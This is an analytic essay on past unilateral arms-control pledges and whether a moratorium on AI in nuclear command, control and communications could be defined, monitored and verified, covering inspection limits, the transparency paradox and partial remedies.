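On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the American stockpile and limited research to defence. He attached no conditions. The United States gave up little, because his advisers doubted that the weapons had much military value and the country could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons. It also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from building such cheap weapons.

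The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological weapons. The following year it and the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspections. At that point the American decision to renounce biological weapons looked like a great success.

The Soviet government then expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes with a civilian cover, which did much of the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

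Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues believed the United States was still making biological weapons too. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in late 1991, two decades after the United States began destroying its stockpile. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that US intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If so, US intelligence was undermining the reassurance that destroying the stockpile could have given Moscow.

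American compliance was not perfect either. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, although Nixon had ordered the destruction of toxin weapons as well. A president who banned neural networks from nuclear command might also struggle to find out whether every classified office had obeyed.

Nixon's decision still left the United States safer in one respect, because matching the Soviet programme would have meant producing more pathogens that could escape. The United States also lost little by keeping its word. But the case is the clearest evidence that a rival can match a pledge in public and break it in secret for decades.

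### Gorbachev's two test moratoria

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised not to test until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States also stopped. He extended the halt several times, although the United States conducted more than 20 tests while it lasted.

The Reagan administration wanted tests to develop new warheads and check old ones, and it dismissed the halt as propaganda. It invited Soviet experts to watch a test in Nevada instead of joining.

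Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing was unusually open to outside monitoring. In July 1986 a private American environmental group, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. In August the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union also refrained from larger ones, but it dropped the measure before Gorbachev met Reagan in Iceland that October. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after a pause of almost 19 months.

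The effort did not produce the American halt to testing that Gorbachev had asked for. But it gave American scientists experience of monitoring inside the Soviet Union, and the two governments began new talks on testing later in 1987.

In October 1991 Gorbachev declared another moratorium on nuclear tests, this time for a year. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American tests, which later presidents extended, and Britain had to stop because it tested in Nevada. China stopped in 1996 after finishing a series of tests.

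The United States ignored Gorbachev's first pledge but matched his second, though he made much the same promise both times and other countries could check it in much the same way. By the time of the second, the Cold War was ending and Washington had less need for new warheads, so more members of Congress thought the country could do without testing. The second pledge also required less of Moscow, which had less choice about testing after authorities in Kazakhstan closed the main Soviet test site that August.

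### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

Gorbachev's second moratorium was part of a reply to President George H. W. Bush. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,150 warheads. He also took some bombers and long-range missiles off alert and removed nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. The removal from ships and submarines applied in "normal circumstances", a phrase quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, so he could put the weapons back in a crisis.

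Bush did not make these steps depend on a Soviet response, but he challenged Moscow to take similar ones. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls this approach "unilateral-reciprocal". Gorbachev responded eight days later. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, judge that he largely reciprocated in kind. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships and submarines. In January 1992 Bush announced further steps, and Boris Yeltsin replied for Russia the next day.

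Koch reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the fastest reduction in the country's history. Declassified figures show a drop from about 21,400 warheads to 11,000, although that drop includes weapons that Washington was retiring for other reasons. The Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov estimated that the Soviet Union had 21,700 tactical warheads in 1991 and that its promises required it to eliminate 13,700 of them.

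Nobody has confirmed those Soviet figures. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* treats the initiatives as political commitments without verification. The two sides did not have to exchange inventories, let inspectors count warheads or prove that they had destroyed any. Russia later reported that it had reduced its tactical arsenal by three-quarters, while American officials complained that it had not kept all its promises about ground-launched weapons. The US government now estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. That implies a large reduction since 1991, but it leaves the size of the arsenal uncertain by up to 1,000 warheads.

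Gorbachev's reply to Bush's pledge is the best evidence that one state's restraint can cause another's. It came quickly and dealt with the same kinds of weapon, which strongly suggests that Bush's speech made a difference. But Moscow already had its own reasons to do what Bush asked. After the failed coup of August 1991, both governments feared losing control of weapons scattered across a disintegrating country, and the Soviet Union had wanted limits on naval nuclear weapons for years. American short-range missiles and artillery in Germany had meanwhile lost most of their purpose. Bush's pledge probably determined when Gorbachev acted and how far he went.

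### Tests in space and the return of old weapons

The United States pledged in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, five months after Russia conducted one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that 16 such tests since 1968 had left more than 6,300 pieces of debris. The State Department said that many countries could check compliance and identify a violator. A missile that destroys a satellite is hard to hide, and the debris can stay in orbit for years.

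The United States gave up little by making this pledge. As the Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out, it depends heavily on satellites and has not announced plans for a dedicated weapon of this type since the Cold War. The pledge's wording also allows it to fire missiles at simulated targets in orbit, which would help develop the same capability without creating debris.

Canada joined the US commitment to halt kinetic anti-satellite tests in May 2022, and France became the ninth country to follow the United States that autumn, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). The Secure World Foundation's *Direct ascent antisatellite missile tests* counts 37 participating states, including the United States, by October 2023. Of the four countries that had demonstrated such a weapon, only the United States had joined. Russia,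 China and India had not.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions (*Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Russia and China voted against it and India abstained, SpaceNews reported. Russia and China objected that the text did not stop states from developing, keeping or using the weapons, and preferred their own proposal for a treaty on weapons in space. Six months later, according to SpaceNews, supporters were still trying to turn votes into national pledges. The norm the United States had created was mostly among countries that had no such tests to give up.

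Russia also failed to get reciprocation for a moratorium of its own. After the treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did so in the same region. NATO governments dismissed the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed a missile that violated the treaty. Putin later suggested mutual inspections, but the two sides did not agree on any. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

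The nuclear testing moratoria that began in the 1990s are also under strain. In October 2025 Donald Trump ordered tests on "an equal basis" with other countries. TRT World's *Fresh US nuclear tests may unleash dangerous 'domino effect'* reports that in February 2026 a senior American official, Christopher Yeaw, repeated the plan and Russia warned of a chain reaction. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that American experts expected other states to test if the United States did, and to use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

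By the end of August 2026, the United States had still not conducted a nuclear test explosion. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts fewer than 12 test explosions worldwide in the previous three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty that would ban all nuclear tests is not in force, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) describes the voluntary testing moratorium as in doubt.

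Part of the dispute concerns what monitors can detect. *Rusia amenință SUA*, from the Romanian news site Digi24, reports that the United States accuses China of a secret underground test on 22 June 2020 with a yield of ten tons. China denies it. A ten-ton explosion is about 1,500 times weaker than the Hiroshima bomb. A tester can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) describes an American experiment to help detect this. Even after decades of work on seismic monitoring, when one government accuses another of a small secret test, other countries may be unable to tell who is right.

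### The human-control pledges of 2022 to 2024

The closest precedent for a moratorium on AI in nuclear command is the promise of human control that Britain, France and the United States made in 2022. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said Washington would welcome similar statements from China and Russia. Xi Jinping made one jointly with Joe Biden that November, but Russia did not join them.

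Two former officials describe the American side of these events in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Pranay Vaddi was senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire worked at the White House after serving as a State Department expert on nuclear arms control with Russia. McGuire recalls that when he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States renounce AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that. He thinks the sentence got into the 2022 posture review almost because those officials had "bigger fish to fry".

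According to Vaddi, the United States then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from China. He calls the result much simpler and less expansive than the American statement. Both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting, which he considers a win, but he says, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". McGuire adds that Beijing is rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy.

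Vaddi says Britain and France adopted their versions after the United States. The British strategy and the joint paper were both published before the American review, but the Pentagon had sent Congress a classified version in March 2022, so American officials may have written theirs first. In any case, coordination among three allies that publish a joint paper is little evidence of how rivals behave.

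China's statement has at least three possible explanations. China might have imitated the three Western states because their restraint reassured it or set a standard it wanted to meet. It might have agreed to the statement Biden requested in exchange for something else. Or it might never have intended to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and only needed a suitable occasion to say so. All three explanations fit the sequence of a Western pledge, an American request and then a Chinese statement.

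Imitation is the explanation that fits the details least. China waited more than two years, did not adopt the wording on "informing and executing" decisions, and spoke alongside the American president instead of issuing its own declaration. If the American example had been enough to persuade China, the United States would not have needed its long diplomatic effort.

The two years of work and the timing at a summit are consistent with bargaining. No American concession is publicly known, but Washington's concession may have been to accept weaker wording than its own. China also had wider reasons to want a successful last meeting with Biden and to appear responsible about AI.

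China's narrow promise fits what it already preferred. Its Communist Party leaders keep tight control of nuclear weapons and say they would never use them first, so they have little reason to delegate a launch to software. The timing also supports this reading. China suspended its official arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* also describes this suspension. Yet China joined the AI statement four months later, so it evidently saw the statement as a smaller concession than holding the talks.

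The last two explanations are probably both correct, in that China already accepted the principle and American diplomacy persuaded it to say so. That is an achievement, since a public promise can embarrass a government that later changes its mind. But it does not show that the 2022 pledges changed any Chinese plan. Only internal documents or a cancelled programme could show that, and neither is public. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites SIPRI researcher Lora Saalman, who sees the principle as an important point of convergence even though both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear systems.

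Russia received the same request in 2024 but did not make its own statement until 2026. The statement described what Russia already did, so it too looks more like an existing position than a response to Western restraint.

More promises may have followed in November 2026. Before Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, on the Russian site Pravda.Ru, cited a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were seeking an agreement on human control over nuclear use. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026), their declaration of 19 November promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. The article reports no joint commitment on AI. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that advanced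 AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). It is unclear whether Beijing would describe the understanding in the same way.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on either subject alone. The record since 2022 supports this for promises about the final decision. A moratorium looks less likely on that record, and the officials behind the American pledge did not want one. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to benefit early warning greatly.

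### What separates the successes from the failures

Neither how much a country gave up nor how easily others could monitor its pledge explains whether rivals reciprocated. Gorbachev gave up more in 1985 than the United States did in 2022, and other countries could monitor both pledges fairly well, but in each case the main rivals refused to reciprocate. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union both made large reductions, though neither could verify the other's.

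The rival's own interests better explain whether it reciprocates. Moscow did so in 1991 because it wanted to secure its scattered warheads, while Washington declined in 1985 because it wanted to keep testing. This explanation can easily become circular, because anyone can infer from a state's reciprocation that it wanted to reciprocate. It is safer to look at what the rival said and did before the pledge. American officials were openly defending their tests in 1985, and the Soviet Union had been asking for naval limits long before Bush offered them.

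Visibility seems to matter more for whether restraint lasts. The 1963 test ban covered tests that other countries could detect, and its three original parties have kept to it for six decades. The Soviet biological weapons programme survived under the Biological Weapons Convention because outsiders could not get into the laboratories. But visibility does not guarantee that restraint will last. Everyone could see that Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing, but he ended his moratorium because the Americans kept testing.

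States have also responded faster when a rival ended its restraint than when the rival began it. The United States took seven months to match the Soviet halt in nuclear testing in 1958, but two weeks to resume testing after the Soviet Union did in 1961. A government that declares a moratorium should therefore expect withdrawing from it to have consequences, even if declaring it had few.

The nine historical pledges or exchanges of pledges in the table below cannot support a precise rule. In six, a rival eventually made a similar promise. In only three (the halts of 1958, 1963 and October 1991) could other countries largely confirm that the rival was also keeping it. If the nine were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 30% to 93% for the share of pledges that a rival matches in words, and about 7% to 70% for the share matched in a way others can confirm.

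These cases are not a random sample, because historians remember dramatic successes and failures, and hardly anyone records restraint that nobody noticed. The cases also influenced one another, since the four test pledges belong to one long argument about the same weapons. Most involve the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, so they are weak evidence of how China would respond. Judgements about what states gave up and why are also open to dispute, and a different author could classify a case or two differently.

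### Where a moratorium on AI in NC3 would fall

Compliance with a moratorium on AI in nuclear command would be about as hard to observe as compliance with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. In both cases the forbidden work could take place inside ordinary buildings and resemble permitted work. Software is in some ways harder to detect, since it can be copied in seconds and there is no pathogen whose escape could expose the work.

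How much the Pentagon would give up under the moratorium is less certain. If it has little immediate use for neural networks in nuclear command, it would give up little, as with the anti-satellite pledge. If AI greatly improves early warning, it could give up more than under any of the test moratoria, because the AI moratorium would affect the daily operation of the forces and not just the development of new weapons.

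The historical record suggests that a rival may promise to match restraint that requires little sacrifice and is hard to observe, but that the promise does not show whether the rival has changed anything. Even that promise would be harder to obtain than it was in 2024, because China and Russia had little reason to want machines to order a launch but have not shown a similar reluctance to use AI in warning or planning. Both might still stop for their own reasons if they came to fear accidents, as Moscow did with its scattered warheads in 1991. The last row of the table is therefore a judgement about a pledge that no state has made.

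| Pledge | Cost to the state making it | Condition | Could others see compliance? | Rival's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1958 | Low at first, then moderate | Others stop too | Mostly, except small underground tests | US and Britain stopped after seven months | Soviet tests resumed in 1961 |
| US halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Low | Others also refrain | Yes | Soviet Union signed a treaty within two months | Treaty still in force |
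| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Low | None | Hardly | Soviet Union joined a ban and secretly broke it | Convention still in force |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985 | Moderate, though Washington disputed this | Extension tied to a US halt | Mostly | US kept testing | Soviet tests resumed in 1987 |
| US cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Moderate, since many weapons had lost their purpose | None, but Bush asked for a reply | Partly | Soviet Union replied in eight days | Deep cuts, with Russian compliance disputed |
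| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, October 1991 | Low | Limited to one year | Mostly | France and the US stopped in 1992, China in 1996 | In doubt since 2025 |
| Russian limit on intermediate-range missiles, 2019 | Little or none, according to NATO | No US deployment in the same region | Partly | NATO rejected it | Russia ended it in 2025 |
| US halt to destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Low | None | Yes | Russia and China refused; 36 other states joined by October 2023 | No announced end |
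| Western human-control pledges, 2022 | Very low | None | Hardly | China affirmed a narrower version in 2024 | Still declared policy |
| Moratorium on AI in NC3 (hypothetical) | Low if AI adds little, high if it greatly improves warning | Probably a matching pledge | Hardly | A matching promise is possible but less likely than in 2024 | Would depend on trust or new means of checking |

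## Whether the pledge can be defined and checked

Nobody can check a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command until the state making it says which software the promise covers. Three wordings span most of the range. A *broad ban* would read "no AI in NC3". A *machine-learning ban* would read "no machine learning in warning, targeting or launch functions". Machine learning here means software that derives its rules from examples, as neural networks do. A *recommendation ban* would read "no AI that recommends or initiates nuclear use".

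Any of these would become a moratorium if the state added an end date or a condition for ending it. The recommendation ban is closest to the human-control pledges governments have already made, but it would also stop software from advising a leader to launch.

### Five hard cases

Suppose the United States runs five systems, all built on trained neural networks, so nobody can dispute that they contain AI:

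1. A network filters data from infrared satellites. It discards sunlight and forest fires and passes likely missile launches to warning officers.
2. A network learns what normal traffic on a command network looks like and flags anomalies that might be an intruder.
3. A network predicts when parts will fail on an aircraft that relays launch orders to submarines.
4. A language model at an intelligence agency summarises reports on an enemy's conventional forces. The president later sees the summary.
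5. During a war, a network proposes newly located missile launchers as targets. Planners can then assign conventional or nuclear weapons to them.

The table uses the American definition of NC3, which, according to Su and colleagues, covers situational awareness, planning, decision making, force direction and force management. Its verdicts are interpretations because no state has adopted any of these texts.

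| System | Broad ban | Machine-learning ban | Recommendation ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared filter | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Network defence | Forbidden | Disputed | Allowed |
| Aircraft maintenance | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Intelligence summary | Disputed | Disputed | Allowed |
| Wartime target proposals | Disputed | Forbidden as written | Disputed |

A government could contest three of the broad ban's five results, even though that ban sounds the strictest. The relay aircraft is plainly part of NC3, but the maintenance program runs in a repair depot and produces a list of parts, so a government could say the depot is outside the system. A critic could answer that "force management" includes keeping the equipment working.

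Whether the machine-learning ban covers network defence is disputed, because software that guards a warning network does not itself warn of an attack but could still interfere with warning. A real missile attack would produce a sudden burst of unusual traffic, and a program that can act alone might mistake the burst for an intrusion and disconnect a radar. A carefully worded ban could allow software that alerts staff and forbid software that disconnects equipment. This is a practical question for Washington because, according to Scharre and Depp, cybersecurity is one area where AI is already entering NC3.

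Whether the machine-learning ban covers the intelligence summary depends on what "warning" means. Tactical warning is the news that missiles are in the air, whereas strategic warning is evidence that an attack may be coming. Su and colleagues count intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance as part of strategic warning, so a ban that covers it would apply to much of the intelligence agencies' work. A ban limited to tactical warning would still let software select what the president reads. Under the broad ban, the dispute is over whether a model counts as part of NC3 if it sits outside and only its output goes in. The recommendation ban allows the summary as long as it describes events without proposing a response, although the words "preparing to launch" might influence a president more than explicit advice would.

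The machine-learning ban forbids the target software because it covers "targeting" without specifying which weapons. Read literally, it would also restrict conventional war, and Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. A government would therefore want to insert the word "nuclear". Whether the ban covered the software would then depend on which weapon the planners chose after the software had finished. The broad ban has the same problem, because a conventional headquarters might own the software. Under the recommendation ban, a government could argue that proposing a target is different from proposing a nuclear strike on it. That argument would be weak if the software also matched a nuclear weapon to each target.

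Two states could also make the same promise and give up different things. Su and colleagues write that in China, the term NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command-and-control systems. If both governments declared "no AI in NC3", the United States would have to remove the infrared filter, while China could argue that its satellites and radars were never part of NC3.

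The machine-learning ban avoids that problem by naming functions, but its technical term is also imprecise. An engineer who sets a radar's alarm threshold by fitting it to old recordings is, in a very simple way, letting examples determine a rule. Engineers could also train a network in a laboratory, study what it had learned and write the useful parts into ordinary software. That software would comply with the ban and be easier to inspect than the network. A usable text would have to specify how simple a fitted formula must be to escape the ban, whether the ban covers software whose output reaches nuclear officers from outside the command system, and which supporting uses are exempt. Each exemption would make the pledge easier to keep, but rivals could suspect that it hides a breach.

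### Why outsiders would see so little

Some weapons are much easier to monitor than others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and looks like nothing else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building that houses it is often full of legitimate commercial secrets.

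Software in a warning centre is harder to monitor than either. A network with 100 million internal values, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes and fits on a memory stick. The computer running the network may be identical to the one beside it, so satellite photographs would not reveal it. Daley considers training the most advanced AI models more visible, because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, but a network that only filters sensor data would probably need far less of both.

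On-site inspection would help less than it does with missiles, because staff can change software much faster than they can hide a missile silo. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. If a warning centre ran a forbidden network on one day in ten, and inspectors arrived on random days without notice, three visits a year would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of catching it, and seven would have a 52% chance. But if staff could switch back to the permitted program while the inspectors waited at the gate, both figures would fall towards zero.

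Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check the installed program against it on each visit. This would establish what one computer was running at the time, but it would not reveal a second computer in another room.

Testing creates another way to cheat. If a moratorium allowed trials of an AI network alongside the existing system, staff could break the pledge just by connecting the trial results to the officers' screens. A government could pass every inspection for years and then make that connection at the start of a crisis.

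It is harder to decide which systems to inspect when nuclear and conventional forces share them. An infrared satellite that watches for nuclear attack also detects conventional missiles, so a network installed for missile defence could end up filtering nuclear warning data. Hays points out that the United States is replacing analogue NC3 equipment with digital systems, which have to work with a planned network joining sensors and forces across the American military. Warning would also rely on a more varied mix of satellites. To follow the data from satellite to president, a Russian inspector would have to examine much of the network that the United States would use to fight a conventional war, which the Pentagon is unlikely to permit.

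### The transparency paradox

To prove that no neural network filters its infrared data, the United States would have to show Russia how it filters them. Russian engineers might learn how faint a launch must be for the system to ignore it, or which natural events a missile could imitate. Openness that reassures a rival can also help it attack, a problem called the transparency paradox.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) repeats an old arms-control argument that transparency lets a state confirm its rival's compliance but may also expose vulnerabilities the state could exploit in a war. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) adds that better technology does not always make an agreement easier, because it may improve espionage as well as monitoring. Whether it helps depends largely on whether the inspected state can show that it controls what the other side learns.

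Daley thinks these difficulties make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Daley is writing about monitoring AI training, where much of the secret information is commercial. In nuclear command, the secret information would show a rival how to blind or deceive a country's warning system, so governments would have even more reason to refuse inspection.

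One answer is what Daley calls "filterability". Monitors would receive evidence about compliance and as little else as possible, and the inspected state could check what they had collected and kept. One cryptographic tool for this, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The United States might one day use it to prove that a computer was running an approved program without disclosing the program. The proof would not cover computers that the United States had left off the list. The technique is also immature for this purpose. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he does not think it shows that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

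A government could try to inspect a rival's software without permission, but that usually means breaking into the rival's network. Su and colleagues report that experts in a dialogue between China and the United States identified cyber espionage against NC3 as a threat to stability. If Chinese officers found American code in their warning system, they could not easily tell whether it was there to check a pledge or to disable the system before an attack.

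Even good monitoring leaves some doubt, and engineers cannot decide how much is acceptable. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley treats the three inspections Khrushchev offered and the seven Washington wanted as political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. An opponent of a pledge on AI could always argue that another computer might be hidden, and a supporter could reply that a breach matters only if it is large enough to affect what officers see.

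### What partial remedies could establish

Each of the eight measures below could establish a limited claim, but none would prove that a state had kept neural networks out of its warning system.

| Measure | What it could establish | What it would miss | Could a state act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What the state forbids its forces to do | Whether they obey | Yes |
| Budget and procurement records | That open funding for a named programme has ended | Secret or general-purpose contracts | Yes |
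| Legislation | That a breach would be illegal, and who must report it | Breaches hidden from the legislature | Yes |
| Exchange of testing standards | How each state judges whether software is safe | Which software is in use | It can publish its own, but an exchange needs a partner |
| Demonstrations on mock systems | That a safeguard works, and what a breach would look like | Whether the real system matches | It can build one, but needs rivals to attend |
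| Separation of warning from launch | That a software error cannot launch a weapon by itself | Software that misleads people | Yes, though proving it requires some access |
| National fail-safe review | That the state has searched for its own weaknesses | Findings that stay secret | Yes |
| Reports to a UN expert group | How national policies compare | Whatever governments leave out | It can report, but other states must help create the group |

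Doctrine is the easiest place to start. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that governments could reduce tensions by publicly defining their AI terms and stating their doctrine on AI and nuclear weapons. Some already publish enough about their command systems to make a precise promise about them. India has said since 2003 that only a political council can authorise nuclear use and that an executive council supplies information for the political council's decisions. India could promise that no language model would write what the executive council sends. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine refers to receiving data on ballistic missile launches, and Russia could specify what kinds of software may produce those data. Both countries could make these statements without revealing how their sensors work.

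Budget records can help outsiders track a pledge over time. If Congress had funded a neural network for missile warning as a separate budget line, the disappearance of that line would be some evidence of restraint. Company announcements also help. Northrop Grumman's work on missile-tracking software for the Space Force, for example, became public while it was still in development. But a missing contract proves little, because the Pentagon could pay for the same work from a secret budget or under a general software contract. China and Russia publish much less about what they buy.

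A law is more useful if it creates a duty to report. Congress could forbid spending on neural networks in nuclear warning and require the STRATCOM commander to certify compliance every year. Auditors with security clearances would check the certificate, and the commander would be at legal risk if it were false. Rivals would see only the public law and that the commander had certified compliance, but they could reasonably give some weight to both if the legislature and auditors were independent.

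Testing standards are awkward for a moratorium because they imply that some AI will eventually enter nuclear command. They are best used to decide when the moratorium should end. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a common American method for assessing these systems, which Washington could adopt on its own. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states that already cooperate could develop such frameworks together, citing earlier cooperation over permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. States can share a test method without sharing the results or the software.

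American engineers could go a step further and build a mock warning centre with invented data, install a forbidden network in it and invite Russian and Chinese specialists to look for the network. If the specialists failed, everyone would know, before a treaty depended on it, that the proposed inspection method was useless. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the monitoring system for the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles. However, the mock inspection would not show that the real American centre resembled the imitation.

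Physical separation is easier to check than software because it involves cables, switches and rooms. A command that wanted to link its warning computers to its launch system would have to install equipment, which takes longer than loading a program and leaves more traces. A state could demonstrate the arrangement on a mock-up and perhaps let visitors see part of the real one. Kimball proposes such firebreaks and wants technical talks about them. Separation could support a pledge against automatic launch, but checking it would not show whether a network is rating threats on the warning side.

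A government's fail-safe reviews of its own nuclear forces can help even rivals who never see the results. If an American review finds and fixes a fault that could have caused a false alarm, Russians are safer whether or not Moscow believes the review took place. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a joint statement with four other groups, describes stronger national safeguards as unilateral measures that need no negotiation, treaty or verification. Its signatories include a former head of India's nuclear forces, a former Pakistani army chief and the president of a Chinese research institute, which suggests the idea appeals well beyond Washington. Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover technical failures in AI models and threats to information security.

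A review is weaker as a means of assurance, because the government chooses the reviewers and may keep everything they find secret. The government could publish the questions the reviewers asked, the number of systems they examined and the number of faults they corrected, without revealing what any of the faults were. Rivals would at least learn whether the reviewers had examined AI in shared intelligence systems or only the launch equipment.

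A UN group could compare such reports and ask governments about the gaps. Resolution 80/23 already invites states to report voluntarily, so a government could begin before any group exists. Su and colleagues think a new forum dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons is unrealistic for now. They see more promise in bilateral and multilateral talks on reducing risk. They also think meetings like the summits on responsible military AI could develop ideas and perhaps lead to a UN expert group later. Existing forums have limits too. The five-power format, for example, leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

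The United States and China could also question each other through their channel for AI incidents, announced in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the channel and the accompanying dialogue have no means of enforcement or verification. It assesses them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. China could use such a channel to ask why an American warning centre had behaved strangely, but the channel would give it no way to check the answer.

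States could also make promises that are easier to observe being kept or broken. Su and colleagues suggest limits on behaviour, modelled on the Soviet-American agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). A state might promise to keep its uncrewed vessels a certain distance from a rival's missile submarines. The rival could sometimes observe a breach without reading any code. The promise would not restrict AI in nuclear command, but it would address one of the fears that push states towards faster warning.

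### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth making

Critics think a pledge that nobody can check is worthless or even harmful. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, claims that China favours international arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage. China's support for arms control cannot prove that motive, but the worry about cheating is reasonable, since the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons.

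Defenders reply that a pledge also governs the state that makes it, because officers learn what they may not install and companies learn what the government will not buy. Su and colleagues expect much of the practical regulation in this field to happen inside states and in their dealings with contractors, because the systems are sensitive. Regulators can enforce higher standards there even when the work is secret. A public text may also give other governments wording to adopt.

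The two sides are mostly talking about different benefits. Let *s* be the safety a state gains by keeping a doubtful network out of its own system, *c* the harm it suffers if a rival secretly uses such a network while it does not, and *q* the chance that the rival does so. Leaving aside any effect on the rival's behaviour, restraint is worthwhile if

*s* > *qc*.

If *s* is larger than *c*, restraint benefits the state even when the rival is certain to cheat. If *s* is close to zero, even a small chance of cheating can mean that restraint leaves the state worse off. If the network would make the state's own system safer, *s* is negative and the state should not give up the network, with or without verification.

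For the infrared filter, defenders have the better case as long as tests show that the network is unreliable, because *s* is then large and a rival's secret filter adds little to *c*. The critics have the better case on software that finds and assigns targets. If a state gave it up while its rival secretly kept it, the state might lose mobile launchers in a war because it could no longer protect them by striking first at the forces hunting them. A promise about targeting also reveals more about a state's intentions, so the most reassuring pledge is also the one that most needs verification.

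The critics are also right that relying on a rival's unchecked promise is dangerous for any government. If the United States scrapped a backup radar because Russia had promised to keep AI out of its launch system, it would be exposed to a violation it could not detect. Keeping the radar would cost money but would make the Russian promise much less dangerous to accept.

A government could get the safety benefit from a secret order, so defenders also have to explain why it should make the order public. The strongest reasons are domestic. A new defence secretary can cancel a secret order without anyone noticing, but reversing a public pledge invites questions. An engineer told to install a forbidden program can point to the published text. Companies that expect the pledge to last have less reason to develop forbidden products and lobby for them.

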